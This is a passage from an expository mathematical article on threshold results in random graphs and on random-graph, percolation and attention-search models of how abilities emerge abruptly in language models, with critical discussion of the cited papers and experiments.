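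He also proved the second conjecture without an extra logarithm for two large classes of graphs. One consists of graphs whose average degree is at least the logarithm of their maximum degree. His bound on the spread includes a factor of Δ^(2/d), where Δ is the maximum degree of H and d is the largest average degree of any of its subgraphs. If d is at least ln Δ, this factor is at most e², or about 7.4. In a regular graph, d equals Δ and the factor is at most 2.1, so the conjecture holds for all regular graphs.

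The other class is trees. This factor is useless for them because every tree has d below 2, which would make the factor larger than Δ itself. Tran's separate argument for trees uses their recursive structure and doesn't limit their degrees.

### Elements with unequal probabilities

In the version of the theorem in *A simple proof of the non-uniform Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, each element x has its own probability q_x. The cost of a set S in a cover is then the product of the probabilities of its elements. Suppose every cover costs at least 1/2, and no minimal set has more than ℓ elements. The random set then has the property with probability at least 1/2 if the probability of each element is raised to

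p_x = 1 − (1 − q_x)^M, where M = 4⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ + 7.

This is the probability that x occurs in at least one of M independent copies of the original random set. For a perfect matching on a million vertices, ℓ is 500,000 and M is 83.

When elements have different probabilities, there is no single number p_c. The combinations of probabilities that give the property probability 1/2 form a surface, and it can be hard to tell whether a given combination is above or below it. De Silva and Gao extended spread measures to this setting in 2026 to prove that a combination is high enough. Their condition is that a random set T contains any given set S with probability at most twice the product of q_x over the elements x of S. The uniform distribution is often a poor choice for T because T should contain likely elements more often than unlikely ones.

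They tested the method on perfect matchings in the stochastic block model, in which the vertices belong to blocks and the probability of an edge depends on the blocks of its two ends. Their criterion uses a non-random auxiliary graph that joins two vertices if the probability of an edge between them is at least α·(ln n)/m, where m is the size of the larger of their blocks. If this graph has a perfect matching for some α that tends to infinity, the random graph almost surely has one too.

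The converse can fail. Suppose one block has two more vertices than the other. All edges that touch the smaller block are present, and each edge inside the larger block has probability ρ. A perfect matching then needs only one edge inside the larger block, since the remaining vertices can be matched between the blocks. With a million vertices in total, ρ = 10^(−11) gives a perfect matching with probability 71%, but the test would require ρ to be well above 0.00003.

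De Silva and Gao found that the test gives the right order in many other cases. In the Chung–Lu model, each vertex has a target degree, and two vertices are joined with probability proportional to the product of their target degrees. With only two target degrees, the test is correct up to constant factors when at most n^δ vertices have the higher one, for a fixed δ < 1. It is also correct up to constant factors when at least half the vertices have the higher one and at least a fixed power of n have the lower one.

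## Random-graph models of how language models combine skills

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The loss falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data, but some abilities seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Researchers call these abilities emergent. Since 2023, several researchers have used random graphs to explain emergence. Depending on the paper, emergence means a gradual gain in competence, a jump in the number of skills learned, or the growth of a giant component of skills that can be combined.

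### Skills linked to texts

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start with a graph whose vertices are skills and short texts. An edge joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. Each text requires k skills drawn at random. Their example is Terry Winograd's sentence about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader needs skill at resolving pronouns, an understanding of causes, and some knowledge of councils and permits. Other sentences with ambiguous pronouns require quite different knowledge, so random combinations of skills are a reasonable first guess.

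Arora and Goyal assume an empirical scaling law rather than modeling training. Under this law, part of the loss is unavoidable because people can continue a text in many ways, and a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the rest, the excess loss. They also assume that the excess loss closely tracks the model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the texts. They define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on questions about texts that require that skill.

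Suppose the model makes serious mistakes on a share θ of the texts. These texts could be concentrated on a few skills, because what the model has learned depends on the graph. The main theorem therefore covers every possible set of bad texts of this size. Take α < 1 and β > 1 with αβ < 1. With probability close to 1, all but a share α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their texts in the bad set, provided that

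H(θ) < kθ·D,

where H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1−θ) ln(1−θ) and D = αβ ln β + (1−αβ) ln((1−αβ)/(1−α)). (This is their condition, rearranged.)

The proof uses the first-moment method. With N texts, there are about e^(H(θ)N) possible bad sets, and each has kθN edges to skills. A given group containing a share α of the skills receives a share α of these edges on average. The probability that it receives a share αβ or more is at most e^(−kθND). Texts greatly outnumber skills, so the number of skill groups has little effect on the bound, and the condition makes the expected number of exceptions tend to 0. Errors cannot all fall on a few skills because every bad text counts against k random skills.

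With k = 8 and α = 20%, the theorem limits the error rate on at least 80% of the skills. As the share of bad texts falls from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, this limit falls from 56% to 31%, 16% and 9%, without a sudden drop. Arora and Goyal remark that the first signs of improvement appear once the loss is below some threshold, but this is only the point where their guarantee becomes informative, which in this example is when about 40% of the texts are bad. They think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term, since performance on most tasks improves gradually.

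### From single skills to combinations

The theorem extends to combinations of skills if we join the texts at random into bundles of t and count a bundle as bad when any of its texts is bad. Each bundle requires tk random skills, which we can treat as k random groups of t skills. Bundling multiplies the error rate by at most t. If scaling divides the loss by t, the guarantee for groups of t skills is therefore the same as the guarantee for single skills before scaling.

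Under the assumed scaling law, a model ten times larger is as competent at pairs of skills as the original was at single skills. A model a hundred times larger is as competent at groups of four, and one a thousand times larger is as competent at groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are more than 10^27 possible groups of eight, so a training set of 10^13 words cannot contain most of them. Arora and Goyal conclude that the model must be competent at combinations it has never seen.

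The proof does not show that the model can use all eight skills together in a single new sentence. The skills of one group can come from different texts in a bundle, and the model only has to answer the questions about each text correctly.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests that stronger ability. A model is given k skills, chosen at random from a list of 101, and one of 100 topics, and must write a short text on the topic that shows all k skills. One prompt calls for two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a valid if-then argument. For k = 5 there are about 79 million sets of skills, or 7.9 billion prompts once topics are included, so memorised answers are of little use. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did reasonably well at k = 5, while most others struggled at k = 3. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers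 at k = 5 combined skills and a topic in a way that did not occur in its training data.

That result from 2023 supports the claim about new combinations, but it cannot confirm the predicted rate of one doubling per tenfold increase in scale, because the models differed in training data and fine-tuning as well as in size. Later work showed that fine-tuning can greatly improve how well a model combines skills without making the model larger. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4 that each combined at most three skills, all literary or rhetorical. On a test with three skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, the rate of perfect answers rose from 4% to 37%. The rate also rose for four skills, more than any of the fine-tuning texts had combined.

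### Learning by peeling

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) keeps the graph of skills and texts and adds a model of how skills are learned. The number of skills in a text is Poisson with mean s, and the number of training texts is R times the number of skills. The paper's simplest learner can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows all the other skills in that text.

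The learner begins with texts that require a single skill. Each skill it learns leaves fewer unknown skills in other texts, some of which then have only one left. The process ends when no text has exactly one unknown skill. Engineers call this procedure peeling and use it to decode error-correcting codes, where an equation with one missing symbol can be solved for that symbol.

Let u be the share of skills that remain unknown at the end. A text that contains a particular skill has su other unknown skills on average, so the learner can learn the skill from it with probability e^(−su). Each skill occurs in sR texts on average, and it stays unknown only if none of them can teach it. This gives

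u = e^(−sR·e^(−su)).

The learner starts at u = 1 and stops at the largest solution. If s is at most e, or 2.718, this solution falls continuously as R increases. If s is larger, it jumps at a certain R:

| Mean skills per text, s | Texts per skill at the jump, R | Skills learned just before | Skills learned just after | Texts not understood, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 46% | 90% | 80% and 26% |
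| 4 | 1.47 | 30% | 99.7% | 94% and 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 23% | over 99.99% | 98% and 0.002% |

These values agree with the thresholds of about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 that Liao and colleagues read off their curves. The change is a true jump, unlike the growth of the giant component. Riordan and Warnke's theorem ruling out jumps does not apply because it concerns the size of the largest component, not the result of peeling.

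A chain reaction causes the jump. With five skills per text on average, only 3.4% of texts require exactly one skill, so the learner has few starting points. Below the threshold, each newly learned skill makes too few other texts usable, and learning stalls. Slightly above it, learning continues past that point until the learner has learned almost everything.

The location of the jump depends heavily on the learning rule. If the learner can handle two unknown skills in a text, the threshold for s = 4 falls from about 1.5 texts per skill to about 0.5. A real network can presumably learn a little from a text with many unfamiliar elements, but this all-or-nothing rule does not allow for that. The skills are also hidden, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, so one cannot check the prediction by counting s and R in a training set.

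They then ask whether the learned skills are connected. Two learned skills are associated if they occur in the same text. If ζ is the share of skills learned, a giant component of associated skills appears when

s²Rζ > 1,

which is the condition that a learned skill has more than one associated skill on average. For s = 1 this happens at R of about 1.5, when the learner already knows about two thirds of the skills. So it can know most skills separately before they form a connected network.

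For s = 5, Liao and colleagues describe the skills and their associations as emerging together at R of about 2.5. Under their condition, a giant component already exists near R = 1, but it can contain only learned skills, which are then about 4% of the total. At the peeling threshold, it grows from at most 23% of all skills to nearly all of them. The sudden change is again in the learning, and the connections follow from it. Because the condition assumes that the learner acquires each skill independently, their simulations depart from it at s = 1 and s = 2.

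### Linked skills and a giant component

Nayak and Varshney (2024) object in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* that a threshold in texts per skill does not explain why larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack. In their random-graph model, a language model learns concepts instead of skills through peeling, and the number of concepts is proportional to the number of parameters. Each concept contributes to one skill at each level of difficulty.

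Two skills of the same level are linked if enough different pairs of their concepts occur together in the training texts and the model has acquired the easier skills that both require. Nayak and Varshney then assume that composition is transitive, meaning that if the training texts contain enough combinations of skill A with skill B and of B with C, the model can also combine A with C. Under this assumption, the model can combine any two skills connected by a path of links.

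They treat the resulting skill graph as a G(n,p), so the giant component contains a share g of the skills, where g solves the same equation as before. A task that requires m skills is solvable if all m are in the giant component. For randomly chosen skills, this gives

accuracy ≥ g^m.

In a large graph the bound is nearly exact, because randomly chosen skills hardly ever lie together in a small component. For tasks with five skills it gives these values:

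| Mean degree of the skill graph | Share of skills in the giant component, g | Accuracy on tasks with five skills, g⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Accuracy is a continuous function of the mean degree, c. Nayak and Varshney call the change a phase transition, which is correct for the appearance of the giant component at c = 1, but accuracy does not jump there. Just above c = 1, g is about 2(c − 1), so accuracy is about 32(c − 1)⁵, which is still below 0.04% at c = 1.1. A benchmark would show no change at the transition, and accuracy rises fastest near c = 1.9.

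As with the giant component, choosing a cutoff still gives a sharp threshold. For a cutoff of at least 50% accuracy, the threshold is at a mean degree of 2.35.

### Where the steepness comes from

The plots in Nayak and Varshney nevertheless show accuracy rising almost like a step as the model grows. The giant component alone cannot produce so steep a rise, because the mean degree must increase by a factor of 2.4, from 1.05 to 2.56, for the component's share of the skills to go from 10% to 90%.

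The power m does not make the rise much steeper either. For m = 5, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the mean degree grows from 1.58 to 3.95, a factor of 2.5. Requiring five skills moves the rise to a higher mean degree but barely changes this factor.

A power can, however, hide gradual progress on the separate parts of a task. Zhao and colleagues report both the share of requested skills that a text shows and the share of texts with full marks. Their fine-tuned model, tested on all skills, had these results:

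| Skills requested, k | Share of requested skills shown | That share to the power k | Texts with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 66% | 65% |
| 3 | 73% | 39% | 33% |
| 4 | 69% | 23% | 15% |
| 5 | 62% | 9% | 6% |

A typical attempt shows about three of the five skills, though someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the model can hardly combine them. Full marks also require a text to make sense, stay on topic and keep to the length limit, but raising the per-skill success rate to the power of the number of skills already explains most of the decline.

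Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made the general argument in 2023 that all-or-nothing scores can appear to jump while a finer measure of the same performance improves smoothly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it. Nayak and Varshney accept this but believe that an underlying ability, such as composing skills, still goes through a real transition. In their model, g measures that ability, and it changes slope abruptly but does not jump.

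Most of the steepness comes from the assumed relation between model size and links. Two skills have a link only if they occur together at least η times, and η is a number that Nayak and Varshney choose for each level. Their formulas make the average number of joint occurrences roughly proportional to the number of training texts. Take 1,000 skills per level, as in their example, leave out the prerequisites, and treat the number of joint occurrences as Poisson. The effect of η on five-skill tasks is then easy to calculate:

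| Joint occurrences needed for a link, η | Increase in training texts that takes accuracy from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 34 | 6% |

The last row corresponds to the middle of the 100 levels. When accuracy is 10%, two skills occur together 19.3 times on average, and only about one pair in 630 occurs together at least 34 times. Raising the average to 20.5 multiplies the number of such pairs by 2.5 and raises accuracy to 90%. This takes 6% more texts and about 13% more computation, because model size grows in proportion to data in this framework, so computation grows with the square of the number of texts.

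A large fixed η makes the rise narrow, as a large number of edges in a clique does, but the rise does not keep narrowing as the graph grows. The required increase in the number of texts approaches a factor of 2.5^(1/η) as the number of skills grows.

Prerequisites add to the effect. At level 64 each skill has six prerequisites, so a link between two skills depends on twelve skills from the level below. If 90% of the skills at that lower level are in the giant component, there is a 28% chance that all twelve are. A small improvement at one level can noticeably increase the number of links at the next.

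The apparent step depends mainly on the rule for when two skills count as linked. It is reasonable to assume that a network needs repeated examples before it can combine two skills, but random-graph theory doesn't supply the value of η. If a single joint example is enough, the same theory predicts a slow rise.

### Mixed levels and plateaus

Measured accuracy usually rises more smoothly than a step function. Nayak and Varshney explain this by assuming that a benchmark contains tasks of different levels, so its accuracy is a weighted average of g^m over the levels and values of m.

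In the example, m varies evenly from 2 to 7, and η, the required number of joint occurrences, grows exponentially with the level from about 1 to about 1,100. If most tasks are near level 50, the separate steps blend into one smooth rise in accuracy. Suppose instead that the tasks form three groups, centred on levels 20, 60 and 95, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. These levels require about 4, 67 and 770 joint occurrences, so the groups become solvable at very different model sizes. Accuracy rises to a plateau near 40%, then to another near 80%, before the last group becomes solvable.

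Nayak and Varshney infer that a plateau may mean more emergence is coming. This follows if the remaining tasks are of a higher level that scaling will eventually reach. But an accuracy curve alone is poor evidence for the model, because a suitable mixture of steps can reproduce almost any rising curve. Testing the model would require determining the tasks' levels beforehand, without using the accuracy curve.

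*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that such models should predict a curve, not just offer an analogy. It also describes a simpler model without links between skills. Each skill has its own frequency in the data, networks learn common skills first, and the loss is the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. If there are many rare skills, the loss falls smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly. Sudden abilities alongside a smoothly falling loss are therefore not evidence for a giant component in particular.

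The most direct successor, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), covers the computing a model uses while answering. It describes reasoning as a random search through the learned skill graph, and derives cases in which longer reasoning produces an ability even though increasing model size alone no longer helps. If that is right, the model size at which an ability appears depends on how long the model may reason. The skill graph is still an Erdős–Rényi graph, with the same assumptions about links.

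### Does composition extend along a chain?

The skills in a giant component can all be combined with one another only if composability is transitive. In a random graph of 1,000 skills with a mean degree of 3, only 0.3% of all pairs are directly linked, but about 88% lie in the giant component. Almost all the pairs that the language model can supposedly combine therefore depend on the transitivity assumption. A typical pair in the component is about six links apart.

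If composition instead worked across at most one intermediate skill, the model could combine only about 1.2% of pairs. This share would grow smoothly with the mean degree, with no threshold at 1. The transition appears only if composition works along chains whose length grows with the number of skills.

Recent experiments give reasons to doubt this, at least in small models. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested 27 ordered pairs of learned skills in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A skill trained alongside certain partner skills worked with the versions of those partners used in training, but not with partners left out of training. Even with new versions of the familiar partners, median success fell to 12.7% in the smaller model and 0.5% in the larger one. The experiments used a particular way of adding skills to small models, so they are weak evidence about what a large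 model learns from ordinary text. They do show that success with a few combinations need not extend to others.

*Select and Improve* (2026) studied chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After a model had trained on two-part examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Another study, which *Select and Improve* acknowledges, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so it is still unclear whether a model needs to train on combined examples first.

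In both cases, the experiments are easier to understand if composition is partly a general ability that a model can learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest this about their own results and call the ability a "meta-skill". Their training combined only literary and rhetorical skills, so it added no direct links between the logic and common-sense skills on which the model later improved. A graph model could still explain the improvement through chains that pass through the trained skills. But if the model became better at combining skills in general, many pairs would become composable at once, and counting links would be the wrong way to predict when that happens.

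### Are the links independent?

The links in G(n,p) are independent, but a text with six concepts can contribute to 15 pairs of skills at once. Nayak and Varshney leave out this dependence when they replace their graph of texts and concepts with an Erdős–Rényi graph.

The effect is large if two skills are linked whenever they occur together in at least one text. Suppose each text contains six skills on average and each skill occurs in 0.5 texts on average, which gives a mean degree of 3. About 61% of the skills then occur in no text and so have no links. If the learner knows all the skills, the equations of Liao and colleagues, which take the texts into account, give a giant component containing 36% of the skills, compared with 94% in an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same mean degree. Accuracy on tasks with five skills is then about 0.006, compared with 0.74 in the Erdős–Rényi graph.

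Shared texts matter much less if a link requires many joint occurrences. With 1,000 skills, texts that contain both A and B rarely also contain C, so the counts for different pairs are almost independent. Variation in the number of concepts per skill is then a bigger problem. Nayak and Varshney use 200,000 parameters per concept, so a model with 70 billion parameters has 350,000 concepts, or 350 per skill on average. Assigning the concepts at random makes this number vary by about 5% between skills.

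When a link requires 34 joint occurrences and the average is about 19, a skill with 5% more concepts has roughly twice as many links. The 5% difference would hardly matter if links formed gradually. The rule that makes accuracy rise steeply also makes some skills much better connected than others, even though the model applies the same assumptions to every skill. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, nodes differ in their number of links only through random variation, and, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes, their degrees do not follow a power law. The mismatch with such a graph is even greater if a few skills are far more common than the rest.

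## Experiments on sudden learning in trained transformers

The skills in these graph models are hidden, so Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025, *A Percolation Model of Emergence*) invented a language in which they knew every possible link. They trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) on this language and tested whether a percolation model could predict when the network would begin to generalise.

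### A language with known links

A grammar first produces a string of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, verb and object. A program fills in the words, following rules about which words go together. In the paper's English analogy, a tall man can walk to a building but a telephone cannot. The invented language has 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among 10 classes. Every property is valid for every entity in its class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15% of those properties. Each class therefore has 162,000 valid pairs, of which training can show about 24,300, so a network that accepts the rest must have inferred that they are valid.

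The network has two layers with two attention heads each. It trains for up to 100,000 steps on 128 newly generated sentences per step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. In 80% of the examples it writes a sentence freely, in 10% it unscrambles a sentence, and in 10% it writes a sentence containing given words.

The network learns the grammar within about 100 steps. Around step 1,000, it learns which subjects and objects go with which verbs, and its accuracy on these constraints rises from almost zero to nearly perfect. The loss drops at the same point, and the two smaller tasks improve soon afterwards. These gains come from sentences that don't require knowing which descriptive properties belong to an entity. Accuracy on descriptive properties stays a little above the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give.

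A third phase begins on the order of 10,000 steps into training. Accuracy on descriptive properties starts to climb, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and reaches 30–35%. Memorisation cannot explain accuracy this high. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so by step 10,000 the network has been trained on some 320,000 of them. Lubana and colleagues assume that a pair must appear at least four times for the network to memorise it, so it could have memorised at most 80,000 pairs, or 5% of the valid ones. Adding the 10% from guessing gives 15%, about what they observed before the climb. By the same calculation, memorising every pair shown in all of training would give only 25%.

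### Percolation among entities and properties

The percolation model concerns only this third phase. It uses a bipartite graph, in which edges run only between two groups of vertices, here entities and properties. An edge joins an entity to a property once the network has been trained on a sentence that pairs them. If the training sentences say that a woman eats, that a student eats and that a student jumps, a path of three edges connects the woman to jumping, and the network could infer that she can jump. Lubana and colleagues propose that the network learns a whole class when a giant component of such connections appears.

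The threshold follows from the same kind of search as in an ordinary random graph. Write |E| and |K| for the numbers of entities and properties, and p for the probability that the network has read a given pair. An entity has edges to about p|K| properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| other entities. The search keeps growing if p²|E||K| exceeds 1, so the threshold is at

p = 1/√(|E||K|),

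or about √(|E||K|) observed pairs. Different classes share no valid pairs, so each class is a graph of its own, with a threshold near √(90 × 1,800), or 402 pairs. For ten classes this makes about 4,025 pairs, the same as √(900 × 18,000).

The percolation model predicts a continuous transition. Just above the threshold, the share of vertices in the giant component grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, as in G(n,p). With these proportions of entities to properties, and ignoring random variation, paths connect 1.8% of a class's entity–property pairs once the network has been trained on 10% more pairs than the threshold. At 50% more they connect 18%, and at twice the threshold 33%. Yet the paper's definition of an emergent capability requires "discontinuous improvement". In the preprint of *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) had required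 only nonlinear improvement, which fits their model better.

### An exponent that matches and one that does not

If the number of observed pairs determines the timing, the number of steps before the third phase starts should grow in proportion to √|K|. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties, a range over which the square root grows by a factor of 1.6. They divided the number of steps by different powers of |K| and looked for the power that made the learning curves line up. For freely written sentences, a power of 0.5 aligns the points where descriptive accuracy starts to climb. As expected, the timing of verb learning does not shift, because the larger languages add only descriptive properties.

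Unscrambling does not fit the prediction. The time at which the network starts to unscramble descriptive sentences grows as |K|^1.5, which means a delay of 4.2 times over the same range. The preprint also fits two straight lines to each curve and takes the point where they meet, which gives an exponent of 1.4. Doubling the number of entities moves the exponent towards 2, although the percolation threshold depends on the square root of |K| whatever |E| is. Lubana and colleagues report these approximate exponents in the preprint:

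| Measure | Exponent of \|K\| with 900 entities | With 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation threshold (prediction) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free writing: descriptive properties are valid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: rank of a valid property among the network's predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unscrambling: whole sentence correct | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Unscrambling: log-likelihood of the correct sentence | 2.0 | 2.0 |

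They do not explain the larger exponents, but suggest that the network must also learn how to unscramble, and that the time this takes depends on the complexity of the language.

The matching exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of properties varies by a factor of only 2.6. Lubana and colleagues also allow the score to be divided by a power of |K|, since no score directly measures the size of the largest component. With this scaling, the best exponent for the average probability of a valid property in free writing lies between 0.5 and 1.0. They choose 0.5 because it aligns the transition points better when the score is unscaled.

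Taken literally, the model also puts the transition much too early. The network processes about 32 descriptive sentences per step, so it has processed 4,025 pairs by about step 130, thousands of steps before the third phase. At that point, four fifths of the properties have not yet occurred in any descriptive sentence, so there is no way to tell which class they belong to. If an edge instead requires the pair to be processed four times, as in the estimate for memorising, the threshold moves to about step 7,300, which is close to what happened. But the predicted time then grows roughly as |K|^0.85 over the tested range, so this simple version of the model can give the right time or the right exponent, but not both.

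A square-root law can arise without a giant component. Two entities become linked when both occur with the same property. Among m observed pairs, the expected number of such coincidences is about m²/(2|K|), as in the birthday problem. Any mechanism that requires a fixed number of coincidences therefore needs a number of pairs proportional to √|K|. The exponent supports the idea that the network learns classes from shared properties, but it cannot show that percolation triggers the learning. It also describes only where the transition occurs, not how steep it is.

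The percolation model also assumes that the network can follow paths of any length. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the correspondence is exact only for an unlimited number of inference steps, but their network has only two layers.

### Many runs of the same network

Lubana and colleagues average three runs per setting and report that the transition points mostly fall in a similar range. On other tasks, outcomes vary widely between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to 250 copies of the same network, differing only in random seed. On several tasks, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

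| Task | Networks | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits | 6 layers with 1 to 12 attention heads each, or 1 to 12 layers with 8 heads | 200 |
| Counting sequences of length 60 after training on at most 30 | 4 layers with 1 to 16 heads each, or 1 to 8 layers with 8 heads | 250 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters | 80 (20 in some tests of the larger model) |
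| Turning statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers with 8 heads each | 80 |

In the addition task, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rises gradually with the size of the network, and so does the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common outcome jumps from failure to success once successes outnumber failures. Researchers who train one network per size see only one draw from the distribution of outcomes at each size. If the chances of success at five sizes were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, one run at each size would show a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time, and nearly all the other series would go back and forth. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose accuracy leaps with size and another whose accuracy rises almost in a straight line. They point out that sharing a seed number does not meaningfully relate networks of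 different sizes.

One change in the addition task is abrupt. Highly successful runs first appear at three layers in one series and at two heads per layer in the other, well below the size at which most runs succeed. In the counting task, no one-layer network of any width could handle the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect at familiar lengths. A larger network is also not always more likely to succeed at counting. As the networks get wider, average accuracy falls and then recovers because the share of successful runs does the same, while the successful runs keep improving.

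Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers took pretrained Qwen models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most of the 80 copies of the smaller model scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored 25% or more. With more than 20% MMLU data, every copy scored around or above the guessing level. The larger model did so consistently with 10%.

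Much of the jump is therefore an improvement in the ability to give a multiple-choice answer at all, and less of it is in knowledge of the subject. The copies also share most of their starting weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how much separately pretrained models would differ.

The question task tests which of two rules a network learns. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, the network should move the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A simpler but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The questions in the training data fit both rules, but the other sentences can encourage one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. Six-layer networks applied one rule more consistently. Most reached 100%, but some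 followed the wrong rule and scored 0%.

Random graphs can behave similarly, since the probability of containing a triangle also rises gradually with density. But well above its threshold, the giant component has almost the same size in all large random graphs with the same mean degree. A capability that depended on a large giant component should therefore look much the same across seeds, except near the transition. The runs of Lubana and colleagues are consistent with this, while those of Zhao and colleagues look more like a property with a coarse threshold, such as containing a triangle.

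All-or-nothing scores, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues blame for apparent jumps, are at most part of the explanation. In the formal-language experiments, the loss itself drops at the boundaries between phases. Lubana and colleagues also object that some finer scores don't reflect the structure of a task. For instance, a score that averages the errors in separate digits rates 22 and 11 as equally good answers to 10 + 11. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with loss and still found separate groups. For the smaller Qwen model with 10% MMLU data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group at the 0.1% level, and with 5%, groups appeared in the loss that were not visible in accuracy. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of the correct next token (a word or part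 of a word) and also found sharp jumps. Because training changes a network's weights in small steps, these jumps are not mathematical discontinuities, but they are still very steep when measured with a continuous score.

### Attention patterns that appear abruptly

Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run, mostly 1,000 steps apart. In their copying task, the prompt contains a string of numbers and then repeats all but the last, which the model must supply. They counted the capability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

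All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. According to the post, models of the same size ended with similar training losses even when their capabilities differed greatly.

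The jump coincided with a change in attention. An attention head determines how much each token draws on each earlier token. Before the jump, two relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model needed to copy. To test whether such patterns caused the jump, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of selected heads in the last checkpoint before it with those from the next checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed except the patterns. The same happened in three more tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

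These results concern single prompts. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the jumps came at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly. Different prompts also relied on partly different heads. On average, 23% of the heads in either of two prompts' top-16 lists appeared in both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads.

Artificial tasks let researchers vary how hard the pattern was to find. In one, the network sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more, each of which depends on whether its own fixed set of three input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The loss falls in separate steps as the network learns the sets for individual output bits. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight, and sets of about eight are the hardest to learn. With eight bits per set, the network made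 almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it finished within 1,000 steps.

The other task used cellular automata, rows of cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. A longer row makes the pattern harder to find, though the pattern itself stays simple. Lengthening the row from 4 to 256 cells made the initial plateau much longer, and with 512 cells the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the network's attention was guided to the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length.

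Adding heads made learning faster in both tasks, as long as each head was large enough for the task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that every head searches for the pattern on its own, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. As a rough model, suppose that each of H heads independently has a small probability f of finding the pattern by the end of training. At least one head then succeeds with probability

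1 − (1 − f)^H.

Raising this probability from 10% to 90% requires about 22 times as many heads. Search can therefore produce an abrupt change within one training run, while the probability of that change rises gradually with model size, even without a graph of linked skills. Treating the heads as independent is a simplification, since copying needs at least two heads with complementary patterns.

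So far the evidence for this mechanism comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from simple tasks. The artificial tasks also use patterns that depend only on position, while much of language depends on content.

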